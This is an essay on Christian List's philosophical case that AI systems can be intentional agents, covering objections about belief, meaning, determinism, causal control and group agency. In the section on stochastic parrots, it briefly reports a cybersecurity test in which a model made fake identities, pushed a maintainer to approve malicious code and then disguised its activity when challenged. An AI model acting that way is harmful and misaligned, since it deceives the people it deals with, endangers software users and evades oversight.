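# Objections to Christian List's account of AI systems as agents, and his replies

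## What does List mean when he says an AI system can be an agent?

Christian List holds that a computer system can act in the same sense as a person or an animal, provided that it has states that function as beliefs and goals and that these states guide what it does. On his view, it does not matter what the system is made of or whether it has feelings. Critics reply that machines only seem to have beliefs, that List's comparison of machines with firms and nation states fails, and that talk of machine agents lets the people behind the machines avoid responsibility.

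List is professor of philosophy and decision theory at LMU Munich. He began in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups reach decisions. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue that some organised collectives are agents in their own right, and List later applied the same approach to machines.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent as an entity in some environment that meets at least three conditions. It has representational states (its "beliefs"), which encode how it takes things to be. It has motivational states (its "desires" or "goals"), which encode how it would like things to be. And it can act on its environment to pursue its goals in light of its beliefs. In List's example, he believes that there is tea in the kitchen and wants to drink some, so he goes to the kitchen. The belief and the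 desire explain his action and also rationalise it, meaning that they show why it was sensible.

Human beings also have emotions, hopes, fears, and the ability to reason about right and wrong. On List's account, an entity can be an agent without any of these.

### The indispensability argument

These conditions define what an agent is. To determine whether a given thing is one, List relies on an argument he made about organised groups. Its first premise is that we cannot explain what certain collectives do unless we ascribe intentional agency to them. Economists, for instance, explain the behaviour of firms by treating them as rational actors pursuing profit. The second premise is that if we have to ascribe a property to an entity to explain its behaviour, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it really has that property. So we have provisional grounds for thinking that those collectives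 really are agents.

The general premise rests on a principle that philosophers of science call the naturalistic ontological attitude, which List traces to W. V. Quine and Arthur Fine. It holds that anyone who wants to know what exists in some domain should consult the best scientific theories of that domain. Physicists, for example, believe in electromagnetic fields, which nobody has seen, because their explanations of what they do see would fail without them. Such grounds are provisional because theories change. List accepts in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that he would have to give up his own conclusion about people if new science came to explain human behaviour without treating them as choosers.

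A machine's agency depends on whether we really need beliefs and goals to explain what it does. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we do for many AI systems, since someone who looked only at the low-level algorithms would miss the systems' cognitive capacities. He relies on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which defines AI as the study of agents that perceive and act. This is weaker support than he has for firms, because the theory of the firm is at least used to explain how firms behave. The textbook definition reflects how designers talk about their systems, and leaves open whether they could explain them in some other way.

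One can also reject the general premise that scientific theories are a guide to what exists. Scientific instrumentalists do, because they treat theories only as tools for prediction. List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, acknowledges this view and sets it aside. He gives a fuller answer in the paper on the naturalistic case, where he is discussing human beings. He argues that unemployment doesn't appear in quantum mechanics, yet it would be absurd to infer that unemployment is unreal. This won't persuade a thoroughgoing instrumentalist, but an instrumentalist's objection applies to electrons as much as to machine agents.

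### Realism, interpretivism and social hardware

List's argument resembles a proposal by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom List credits as an inspiration. We take what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards a thing when we explain and predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from this stance is an intentional system "by definition". This view, known as interpretivism, holds that being an agent consists in being well explained as one, and that there is no further fact to discover.

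List thinks this view, at least in its core form, makes agency depend too much on the observer. He is a realist about agency. He holds that being an agent means meeting the three conditions, and that the success of the intentional stance is evidence that a thing meets them. He compares this success to his driving licence, which indicates that he can drive but isn't what makes him able to.

The two views differ when the evidence is misleading. If a hidden operator controls a robot's every movement by radio, visitors who credit the robot with beliefs and goals will predict its behavior rather well. On List's view they are mistaken, because the beliefs and goals belong to the operator. Taken literally, Dennett's definition makes the robot an intentional system for as long as the predictions hold up. A realist can also allow for agents that nobody has yet managed to interpret, which a strict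 interpretivist cannot easily do.

The three conditions concern only what an entity's states do, so they don't restrict what the entity is made of. This is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system. It allows different materials to carry out the same capacity, which is called multiple realizability. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List distinguishes the biological hardware of people and animals from the electronic hardware of robots and the social hardware of organised groups. In a firm or a court, the members and their rules for reaching decisions play the role that neurons play in an animal. List borrows the phrase "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who coined it for procedures such as voting systems, and suggests that group agents are a special case of AI in which the artificial system runs on people.

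Multiple realizability removes only an objection in principle to AI agency. Someone can accept that a silicon-based system could be an agent and still think that no current program is one.

### Four claims that need separating

List treats the claim that AI systems are agents as separate from the claims that they are free, that they deserve blame when things go wrong, and that it would be wrong to switch them off. He takes a different view of each of these three claims when it comes to present machines.

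List most readily grants AI systems *intentional agency*. In 2021 he wrote that we can certainly think of AI systems as non-biological agents, though some of the weaker ones might be better described as advanced tools. In 2025 he found good reasons to view many of them as having beliefs and desires. In May 2026, on Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*, he was more guarded about large language models. He said that once we can't make good sense of them without treating them as intentional systems, we will have good evidence that they are such systems. He felt that more and more systems are approaching that point.

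As List uses the term, *free will* requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. The agent must have more than one course of action open to it, and its own beliefs and goals must make a difference to what it does. They make no difference when a doctor's hammer makes a person's knee jerk. List does not try to settle whether any present AI system meets these criteria. He contrasts his position with that of Frank Martela, who argued in 2025 that agents built on language models already have "functional free will".

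List's neutrality is more limited than it seems, however, because he also argues that we cannot explain something as an agent without supposing that it has options. If we ask why a self-driving car drove on rather than stopped, we assume that it could have stopped. So on List's view, anyone who grants that a system is an intentional agent has also granted that it has alternative possibilities, and only its causal control remains in question.

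For *fitness to be held responsible*, List also requires moral agency, the capacity to judge one's options right or wrong and to respond to those judgments. The other requirements are knowledge, meaning reasonable access to the information that such judgments need, and control over the choice. For example, List thinks it plausible that chimpanzees have a form of free will, yet nobody holds them morally responsible, because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. As of 2021 he held that existing AI systems did not meet the requirements either, but he saw no reason why an electronic system never could. The 2025 paper says only that AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for being held responsible.

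An entity has *intrinsic moral significance* if it matters for its own sake, and agency does not give it that status. List proposes that the entity must have phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience), or at least the potential for it, and says this may not be sufficient. In 2021 he saw very good reasons to think that neither group agents nor the AI systems of the time had anything close to consciousness. Five years later he told Carroll his hunch was that the dominant view still denied consciousness to current systems, but that all of this was in flux. He treats legal rights separately. A university may own buildings and sign contracts because this is useful to people, and List would consider legal rights for AI systems on the same basis.

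List treats agency and consciousness as separate questions, so he can consistently hold that an AI system acts and chooses, and may one day be responsible for what it does, even if it feels nothing. Evidence against machine consciousness doesn't weaken his claim about agency unless the critic can also show that agency requires consciousness. List knows that some philosophers believe it does, but he prefers to define his terms minimally.

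### Thermostats and chess computers

List himself raises the objection that his account is so undemanding that it includes too much. One can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold, "desires" a certain temperature and "chooses" to switch on the heating. A chess computer fits this description even better, since it evaluates the moves that the rules permit and picks the one that scores best on an objective function, the formula that encodes its goals. If these systems make choices, then even a thermostat seems to have free will.

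List replies that we should ascribe free will to a system only if viewing it as a choice-making agent gives a clearly better explanation. A mechanical account of the thermostat leaves nothing out. We can likewise treat the chess computer as a deterministic system whose states are positions on the board, with a rule that takes each position to the next. Neither description involves choice, and by some standards both are simpler, so talk of agency over-interprets the machines. For human beings, we often have no such substitute. List concludes that the same holds for any AI system so complex that non-intentional explanations become "practically infeasible".

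List's thermostat example is safer than his chess example. Nobody could state the rule that takes each chess position to the next by listing every position. If the only manageable way to state it is "play the move that maximises the objective function", then the rule again involves choice. List concedes in a footnote that one might argue this.

The reply concerns free will and leaves open the more basic question of whether the thermostat is an intentional agent. The thermostat has a state that tracks the temperature, a setting that fixes a target, and a switch that acts on the difference between them. On a realist view, these features ought to settle whether it is an agent, whatever the merits of rival explanations, because explanations are only evidence. Similarly, a person without a driving licence may still be able to drive. So the test of superior explanation cannot by itself rule out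 the thermostat as an agent.

A stricter reading of "representation" might exclude the thermostat, for instance by requiring that a belief be able to serve more than one goal. List hints at such a requirement when he says that we would be crediting these devices with richer cognitive capacities than they plausibly have, but he doesn't say where the threshold lies. A defender could also accept that the thermostat is an agent. List accepts that agents range from simple to complex, and that judgments of free will may come in degrees. Counting the thermostat as a minimal agent would do little harm to the account, since nothing follows about blame or moral concern, but it would make the claim that AI systems are agents much less interesting.

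The phrase "practically infeasible" doesn't specify who must find other explanations infeasible. Suppose that engineers fifty years from now, with better tools, can trace every output of one of today's language models to its circuits and explain the result so that anyone could follow it. The model will not have changed. If its agency depended on the infeasibility of other explanations, it would have ceased to be an agent because other people had become better at explaining it. A listener who commented on the Carroll interview made the same point with a less capable observer, a dog that barks at a door the wind has blown open, convinced that the door decided to open.

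List's realism can accommodate this if he treats infeasibility strictly as evidence. Then only our grounds for calling the model an agent change over the fifty years, and the model either was one all along or never was. The word "provisional" in his argument allows this reading. But the evidence has to be about the system, and the difficulty of explaining a system mostly reflects our own limits. Nobody could explain the earth's atmosphere molecule by molecule, for example, and attributing desires to it doesn't help. List himself cites it as something better explained by physics. The agential explanation supports a claim of agency when it succeeds in cases where it could have failed, and our lack of a workable alternative adds rather little to that support.

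List has a stronger argument, though he made it about human minds. In the paper on the naturalistic case, he contends that descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires are generally irreducible in principle. Suppose that a physical system has infinitely many possible states. A higher-level property, such as wanting chocolate, corresponds to some set of those states. An infinite collection has uncountably many subsets, too many to list even in an endless sequence, but a language has only countably many finite expressions. Almost all of the sets therefore have no finite definition in physical terms, and it would be a fluke if the sets that correspond to beliefs and desires were among the exceptions. If this also held for machines, no future engineer, however capable, could do without talk of goals.

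The argument probably does not carry over to digital computers as it stands. A computer with a fixed memory has finitely many states at the level of its bits, so any set of those states can be defined by listing its members, even if the list is absurdly long. Another listener to the Carroll interview noticed that the argument does not apply to finite systems. A defender might answer that what a machine's state represents depends on its surroundings as well as its bits, and that including the surroundings makes the number of possible states infinite again. List does not make that reply in the 2025 paper. Without it, the obstacle to a low-level explanation is the length of the list, which is again a practical matter.

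He also told Carroll that the levels of description we find worth using, from circuits up to beliefs and goals, depend partly on our interests as observers. A realist can accept this, because descriptions at different levels can all be true, just as maps of a coastline at different scales can all be accurate.

The reply would suit List's realism better if it left out feasibility and relied on whether a system's behaviour varies more dependably with its goals than with any detail of its circuits. List already uses a test of this kind for causal control, and its result depends on the system, regardless of who is studying it. A thermostat passes only trivially. Turning the dial changes the heating, but the thermostat's one "goal" is just the dial's position, so describing it as a goal adds nothing. When a system reaches the same end by many different routes as conditions change, no single component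 need stand in for the goal in this way, and describing the system as an agent would then capture something that describing its parts one at a time misses.

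## Do AI systems have real beliefs and choices, or only the appearance of them?

Whether any current system reaches its goals in this flexible way is partly a question of fact. The best-known reason for doubt comes from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who called large language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. On this account, a model produces a likely continuation of the text it is given and has no view about whether the text is true.

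### Stochastic parrots

List puts the objection in terms of stability. A language model may answer the same question differently for different users or when someone rewords the prompt. If its answers don't reflect anything that stays constant inside it, nothing in it plays the role of a belief, and it fails his first condition for agency.

List takes his reply from the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Developers train a language model to predict text better, and truth is not part of that target. But a model might predict better if some of its internal states tracked the truth, just as someone who has to get from Prague to Toronto does better with accurate beliefs about the route. Belief-like states could then arise as a by-product of training. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether this happens is "largely an empirical matter", and List agrees.

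This shows that one can't infer from the training method that a model lacks beliefs, but it doesn't show that any model has them. The title of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, *Still no lie detector for language models*, suggests that they don't think anyone can yet determine a model's beliefs from its internals.

List's evidence dates from 2023, when Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found states inside language models that encoded where places are and when events happened, and that held up when the prompts varied. Those models are now several generations old, and the finding concerns what information a model contains. Containing information is not enough for belief, since an atlas also contains the location of Prague. To function as a belief, a state has to guide what the system does across different tasks. If someone tells an AI assistant that a meeting has moved from Wednesday to Thursday, and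 the assistant believes it, then the calendar entry, the email to the other participants and the answer to "am I free on Wednesday?" should all change.

More recent evidence comes from a cybersecurity test described by Fourie (2026) in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. That last step is hard to explain unless the system somehow represented what others had noticed. A system that only repeated phrases, as a parrot does, wouldn't adjust them to a changing situation.

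In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) cites evidence for the sceptical view. In several studies, the latest from 2026, models that take in both images and text relied too heavily on the text and described things that weren't there. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. The second finding proves little by itself, because biased people still have beliefs. But together the studies suggest that belief-like states in current models are patchy, and that we have to ask whether a particular system has beliefs about a particular subject.

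Some of the inconsistency may also be disagreement between separate agents. List says that free will would belong to the whole AI system, not to the computer that runs it. A defender could add that two conversations with separate memories are two such systems, which may disagree as two people may. Each agent could then be stable, but there would be very many agents, and most would be short-lived.

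The general claim that language models are mere parrots now looks weak. The narrower worry about stability is still reasonable, and List does not dispute it, since he treats the matter as empirical.

### Searle's room and Keshet's thermometer

Keshet's main argument does not depend on whether a model's internal states are stable. He thinks that even perfectly stable states would have only derived intentionality, which is meaning that users and makers give them, while a person's thoughts have intrinsic intentionality, or meaning in their own right. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken. A thermometer that reads 22°C in a freezing room is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, since its reading is about temperature only because people use it that way.

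The philosopher John Searle made the classic case for this view in 1980. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions written in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching symbols with other symbols. The answers read like a native speaker's, but the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that following formal rules, which is all a program does, cannot by itself produce understanding. Functionalists usually reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work mentally, and still not understand Chinese.

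Keshet argues that an agent can be responsible only if it can commit itself to what it does, which requires thoughts that mean something to it and a sense that its actions are its own. A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one, and he thinks this involves no commitment.

Keshet doesn't discuss List, but he does respond to the two ideas List relies on, the intentional stance and functionalism. He says the intentional stance helps us predict a system without establishing what the system is really like. List partly agrees, since he treats predictive success only as evidence of agency. Against functionalism, Keshet argues that a system can match a person's inputs and outputs without its states being "meaningful for it".

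A functionalist can reply on List's behalf that this objection misdescribes functionalism, which concerns how a system works inside. One machine might look up every answer in an enormous table, while another keeps track of what is in the yard and revises its record when the dog leaves. Even if their answers were identical, a functionalist could say that only the second has beliefs.

The functionalist can also ask what "meaningful for it" adds. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realised. If a physical arrangement has it because of what the arrangement does, such as letting a creature notice and correct its own mistakes, then a machine could have it too. If it depends on what the creature feels, the objection is really about consciousness.

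At this point the two sides mostly restate their premises. Keshet says organisation is not enough without intrinsic meaning, and the functionalist says meaning consists in the right kind of organisation. Further tests of language models won't settle this, because each side can interpret any result to fit its own view.

Some of Keshet's supporting claims, however, are factual and easier to assess. Following the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, he argues that a model trained only on text can define words only with other words. That argument weakens as developers connect models to cameras and robots, though Keshet thinks the connection has been poor so far. He also writes that models do not sample their own outputs during training. This is true of the first stage, when a model learns to predict human text, but not of later reinforcement learning, when the model produces its own answers and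 training reinforces the better ones. His description therefore leaves out the stage that most resembles learning from the results of action.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, starts from that later stage and argues for a similar conclusion. For Sarma, an agent must be able to treat some actions as forbidden whatever the reward, and to stop when it is about to perform one. Reinforcement learning combines accuracy, politeness and safety into a single score, so the resulting system can only trade them off against each other. Appealing to multiple realizability does not answer this argument, because the requirements apply equally to organisms, machines and institutions.

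But how a process scores a system doesn't determine how the system works afterwards. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it has produced people who won't give up their principles for anything. Sarma's standard is also far higher than List's. The profit-maximising firm of economic theory, one of List's main examples of an agent, would fail it. Sarma's requirements seem closer to what List calls moral agency.

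### Determinism and levels of description

Another doubt is whether AI systems can make choices, since a computer's program and current state determine what it does next and so seem to leave it only one option. List first points out that people, too, consist of mechanisms. Dennett described each human cell as a mindless micro-robot. List also notes that almost 60% of philosophers in a recent survey thought free will is compatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. But many of them reach that position by denying that a free agent needs alternatives, and List insists that it does.

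He worked out his solution for human beings in List (2012), *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*. To see how it applies to a computer, suppose the machine can be in either of two detailed states, a1 and a2, which differ in a few bits of memory. By fixed rules, a1 always leads to action B and a2 always leads to action C. If we describe the machine more coarsely, by its beliefs and goals, a1 and a2 are the same state, A, and either B or C can follow from A. So the machine is indeterministic at the level of beliefs and goals, even though it is deterministic at the level of bits.

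In the general model, a history assigns a state to every moment. A system is deterministic if any two possible histories that agree up to some time also agree ever after. A function σ maps each detailed state to the coarse state it realises, and may map many detailed states to the same coarse one. List shows that the detailed histories can be deterministic even when the coarse histories, obtained by applying σ at every moment, are not. The coarse facts still supervene on the detailed ones, meaning they cannot differ unless the detailed facts do.

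The dispute is over whether "possible given A" is the kind of possibility that a chooser needs. *No Easy Compatibilism*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, argues that it isn't. If the machine was in a1, then C was never available, even if it seemed possible given A. Its example is a video game in which two next moves seem possible to the player, although the code already fixes which one will happen. A player who found this out would rightly conclude that there had been no alternative. On this view, the openness is ignorance, or "only an epistemic limitation on our part".

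This objection is more vivid for computers than for people. Although nobody can record the exact state of a human brain and run it again, an engineer can save a program's complete state, including the seed of its random-number generator, and in principle rerun it and get B every time.

List anticipated the charge of ignorance in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, again in discussing people. He replies that the critic has merely repeated that the system is deterministic at the lower level, which List already accepts. Indeterminism at the higher level means that the higher-level state leaves more than one future open, whatever anyone knows. He adds that there may be no lowest level to treat as the real one. With Marcus Pivato, he has shown that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

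List's point about endless levels helps little with computers, because their designers specify a level of bits at which everything follows fixed rules. His other reply is better than it may look. The engineer can also hold the machine's beliefs and goals fixed, vary the remaining bits, and see whether both B and C occur. If they do, that is a fact about the machine that holds even though the engineer knows everything about it, so the openness isn't merely ignorance.

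This may not amount to being able to do otherwise, since the machine would have done C only if it had been in a different state. Traditional compatibilists similarly say that a person could have acted otherwise had the past been slightly different. *No Easy Compatibilism* concludes that List's account has the same drawback as theirs, since he too has to let some facts about the past vary.

Elzein and Pernu (2017), in *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock*, argue that theories like List's fail to break the stalemate between those who think determinism threatens free will and those who don't. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, argues from a probabilistic model that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise even at the level of agency. The model rests on assumptions he thinks List is committed to. But Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient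 fixity and agential possibilities*, hold that List's view is consistent if read as classical compatibilism, and that it can then escape recent objections.

That verdict seems right for AI as well. List shows that fixed rules at the level of circuits don't by themselves rule out choice. He does not show that computers have the stronger freedom that opponents of compatibilism want, and he probably doesn't show that people have it either.

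### Causal control

This kind of openness is also easy to achieve. In many chatbots, whether the system does a1 or a2 may depend only on the random seed, and Keshet rightly says that randomness is not authorship. List agrees that free will requires more than randomness. He uses "indeterminism" to mean that an agent has several options, and he also requires that the agent's own states control which one it takes.

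List holds that an intention controls an action if the agent would not have performed the action without the intention, and would perform it again with the same intention in similar circumstances. His example is an intention to vote "yes" in a committee, which meets both conditions because the arm goes up with the intention and stays down without it. The precise pattern of firing neurons does not explain the action, because without it a slightly different pattern could have realised the same intention and raised the same arm.

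One could run this test on an AI travel agent by changing its goal from the cheapest route to the fastest and checking whether its bookings change accordingly. One could then keep the goal fixed and vary the random seed or the wording of the request. If the bookings change with the goal but not with the seed or wording, the goal controls them.

This test is in some tension with the levels reply. If small differences in memory decide whether B or C follows from the same beliefs and goals, then those beliefs and goals don't control the outcome. The varying answers that List's critics cite as evidence against stable beliefs would also count as open alternatives under the levels reply. List can avoid a contradiction by saying that both actions are open to the agent before it forms an intention, and that the intention controls what it does afterwards. For a language model, this requires some state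 between the request and the action, such as a plan, that actually guides the action. A system that drew its actions directly from a random distribution would have open alternatives but no intention controlling which one it took.

The philosopher Frank Martela thinks that some current systems meet all three of List's conditions for free will. In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) considers agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and execution units. His two cases are Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and "Spitenik", an imaginary killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft (Aalto University, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*). He says we have to assume that such agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them.

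Martela's drones are hypothetical, so they can only illustrate the criteria. Voyager is better evidence because it is a real system, and Minecraft makes it easy to apply the test of control, because one can change the agent's goal, leave the landscape unchanged, and watch what it builds.

List calls Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but does not endorse Martela's verdict on current systems. He also rejects Martela's distinction between "functional" and "physical" free will, because it may suggest that the functional kind is inferior. List holds that free will exists only at the level of agency, so there is no physical kind.

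### Consciousness and living bodies

Some philosophers think nothing can really believe or choose unless it has experiences. List replies that consciousness concerns what it is like to be the subject, while agency and free will can be described from outside. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but feels nothing, could meet all his conditions for agency and free will. A being that had experiences but controlled nothing would be conscious without meeting them.

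This shows that the two concepts differ on his definitions, but it gives someone who thinks that belief requires experience no reason to accept those definitions. List (2021) was cautious about machine consciousness, and called the case for giving conscious machines a stronger moral status "very hypothetical" at that time.

His reply doesn't address a separate objection from enactivism, the view that minds arise from the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. Fourie reports that enactivists set three conditions for agency. The system must distinguish itself from its environment without relying on an observer to draw the boundary. It must have standards of success that come from its own conditions of existence. It must also actively regulate its exchanges with the environment. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros apply these conditions to current language models and conclude that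 the models are not agents.

Engineers decide whether "the model" is a file, a server or a conversation, and a wrong answer doesn't threaten the model's survival as a lack of food threatens a bacterium's. Anyone can check these facts from outside, so calling agency third-personal does not answer enactivists who appeal to them. Nor do enactivists have to think that agency requires consciousness. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) draw on enactivism to deny that current AI has even basic agency, but they allow that a bacterium has it without awareness and that a future machine might have it.

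They argue in part that language models merely react to prompts and cannot adapt to new situations. The philosopher Sven Nyholm had earlier argued that people initiate and supervise what machines do, so we should speak of collaborations between humans and robots. List replies to Nyholm that a system may be an agent during the periods when it is active, like an animal whose agency is dormant while it hibernates. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. The Mythos 5 incident is a real example, since the model changed its conduct in response to a challenge in the middle of its task.

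The requirement of a living body is harder to dismiss on such grounds, because no amount of clever behaviour would satisfy it. A defender of List can ask what the requirement adds to our explanations. We explain a hunger striker's actions by her beliefs and goals, as we would anyone else's, even though she acts against her body's needs. An enactivist can answer that she could develop goals only because she was first a creature with needs, whereas an AI system was given its goals by developers. But founders also give a firm its goals, and List still counts the firm as an agent.

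## Do doubts about group minds carry over to machines?

List's comparison of AI systems with firms helps him only if firms are agents, which some philosophers deny. His and Pettit's case for group agents starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three people vote on two claims, p and q, and on whether both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
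| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, describes a university committee deciding whether to give a junior academic tenure, a permanent post that requires being a good researcher (p) and a good teacher (q). The committee must also give reasons for its decision. Each member's views are consistent, but majorities accept p, accept q and reject "p and q". If the committee simply reported these majorities, it would tell the candidate that they had met both requirements but would not get tenure.

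In 2002 List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem. When claims are logically connected, a rule cannot guarantee the group a complete and consistent set of views if it must work for any consistent opinions each member may hold, gives each member equal weight, and settles every claim in the same way, based only on the members' opinions on that claim.

List and Pettit's preferred remedy is to stop settling every claim separately. The committee could vote only on research and teaching and let those results decide tenure. It would then grant tenure even though two of its three members are against it. If there were a third requirement, and each member thought the candidate failed a different one, a majority would still find that the candidate met each requirement. The committee would then grant tenure even though every member wanted to refuse it.

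A second committee whose members held the same opinions as the first's might vote directly on tenure and turn the candidate down. So we can't predict what a group will conclude from its members' opinions alone. List and Pettit infer that such a group has to develop a mind of its own.

The voting results show that a group's views need not match its members' views question by question, but they don't by themselves establish that the group is an agent. A spreadsheet could apply the committee's rule and reach the same verdict, and nobody would call the spreadsheet an agent. To conclude that some groups are agents, List still needs his claim that we can't explain what they do without treating them as agents.

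### Who acts when a group acts?

Manuel Velasquez made what Fourie considers the strongest sustained objection to corporate agency. He argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members and that the corporation only carries out their intentions, though he admits that it also shapes those intentions. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he also argues that corporations have only "as-if" intentionality. On this view, beliefs and purposes literally exist only in the members' minds, although we may describe a firm as wanting something by analogy with people, or the law may tell us to treat it as though it did.

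The committee with three requirements is awkward for the first claim, because no member intends the candidate to have the post. Velasquez could answer that each member intends to follow the procedure, and that the appointment is simply the result. That seems right about where the action originates. But to explain why this committee appointed the candidate and the other didn't, we have to mention the procedure, which belongs to the group.

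Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, thinks we can explain all this without assuming that group agents exist. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who studies how human cooperation evolved. People hunting an antelope together share an aim, take on roles and know what to expect of each other, whereas people who run to the same shelter in a storm each pursue their own aim. In larger societies, common norms allow strangers to cooperate as the hunters do. Spiegel accepts that it can be convenient to describe a firm as a single agent, but she compares this to the laws of thermodynamics, which are also convenient and reduce to the statistics of particles. She would say of the voting puzzle that either the group has failed to form a view or its members go along with whatever the procedure produces.

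Spiegel's comparison with thermodynamics supports less than she wants it to, because physicists who explained heat by the motion of particles didn't show that gases have no temperature. Her objection to List and Pettit's analogy between a group and a brain is better. They argue that we are justified in talking about a person's mind because it is hard to predict what the person will do from their neurons, and that the same holds for groups and their members. But we have other grounds for believing that people have minds, including each person's acquaintance with their own, while the case for group minds depends much more on the difficulty of prediction.

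Pettit had already defended group agents against the charge of fiction in a 2014 paper, *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*. He rejects the views that talk of group agents is mere metaphor, that the agency really belongs to certain individuals, and that social theory could do without group agents. The voting results are most relevant to the second view, because if a group can hold a position that none of its members holds, we can't always attribute its position to an individual.

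Moen tries to show that we can do without group agents even in the cases that List and Pettit rely on. In the tenure committee, B thinks the candidate is a good researcher but a bad teacher, so he opposes tenure. If the committee votes on the two requirements separately and B cares mainly about the result, he has a reason to vote "no" on research as well. C has the same reason to vote "no" on teaching. The candidate then fails on both requirements and is denied tenure, as they would have been in a direct vote.

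Now suppose that B and C care most about the committee's findings on research and teaching. In a direct vote on tenure, they would have a reason to vote "yes" against their own opinion, so that the committee's verdict fits the findings they want. The candidate gets tenure under either procedure, so the members' preferences decide the outcome, and the procedure that was supposed to give the group its independence makes no difference.

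Strategic voting can also produce a belief that nobody in the group holds. Moen imagines a political party whose three members all accept that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions for other reasons, so they vote against every premise that would support a cut, and the party ends up denying that emissions cause warming. Anyone who treated the party as a single rational agent would look for misleading evidence to explain this denial, although there is none.

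List knew about strategic voting long before Moen wrote. He and Franz Dietrich had proved that, for connected questions and under fairly mild conditions, only a dictatorship is immune to manipulation. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit suggested that a group might develop an ethos in which members approve of sincere voting and disapprove of strategic voting, but admitted that they found it hard to see how to bring this about. Moen replies that members would have to know each other's real opinions and disapprove of strategic votes, and that such disapproval is unlikely when those votes bring about the result most members want.

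This is a good objection for small committees. Moen assumes that voters know how the others will vote, which is realistic for three colleagues. It is less realistic for a company in which thousands of people apply rules they didn't write to cases whose overall result they never see. Moen also grants that strategic voting keeps the group's views consistent, so a manipulated committee might still meet List's three conditions for agency. But it would be uncomfortably like the robot whose hidden operator supplies its beliefs and goals. List can deny that such committees are agents and still hold that firms are, because he claims agency only for collectives whose behaviour we can't otherwise explain.

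### What is left of these doubts without members

If the sceptics were right that no group is an agent, two of List's arguments about AI responsibility would fail. He argues that anyone who accepts that group agents can be responsible should accept that AI systems could be too, at least in principle. He also counts corporate responsibility as an existing case of AI responsibility, since he regards a group agent as an AI system that runs on people. He could still keep his definition of an agent and the functionalist case for applying it to machines.

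Velasquez's claim that only members act has no obvious counterpart for a driverless car, which has no members. It is also hard to say that the car's actions originate in its engineers, because when it brakes for a dog, none of them intends it to brake at that moment, and they may never find out that it did. Velasquez's claim about as-if intentionality carries over more easily. It is close to Keshet's complaint that a machine's states mean something only to its users and makers, and functionalists and their critics will disagree about it in the same way.

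Moen's argument requires parts that have preferences and can misreport their opinions. The numbers inside a neural network have no preferences. The argument could apply, though, to a team of AI systems that vote on a joint decision. If each system misreported its findings to get its preferred result, we would have a reason to explain the outcome in terms of the members rather than the team. But we would then be treating each system as an agent with goals, which is what List wants to show.

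Spiegel's preference for explaining wholes by their parts carries over best of the three, with circuits in place of people. Her point about evidence also carries over. We are each directly aware of our own mind, but we have no such access to a machine or a firm, so the case for its having beliefs and goals depends on how well they explain its behaviour.

Other critics accept that groups can be agents but deny that we can learn anything about machines from this. Their main worry is about what Pettit calls *conversability*. We can challenge a well-run company by giving it moral reasons, and it can answer with reasons of its own, perhaps after its ethics committee meets. We can't do this with a hurricane or a cat. But a company may respond to reasons only because the people in it do. An AI system has no people in it, so it might have no source for this ability.

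List credits the worry to an anonymous referee and replies that conversability is multiply realizable. For him, a company's conversability depends on whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, however it does so, and a machine would need a different mechanism. He doesn't claim that any AI system was conversable in 2021.

This reply answers the claim that a machine without members could never be conversable. But it gives little reason to expect that such a machine will be, because every clear case of conversability so far involves human beings. List mentions that engineers can build moral capacities into machines by programming explicit constraints, or by training a system on a large collection of moral decisions and letting it extend the pattern. His example of the second method is a car trained on thousands of traffic situations, each paired with the morally desirable response.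 Such a car might respond correctly every time and still not be conversable, because nobody could argue with it.

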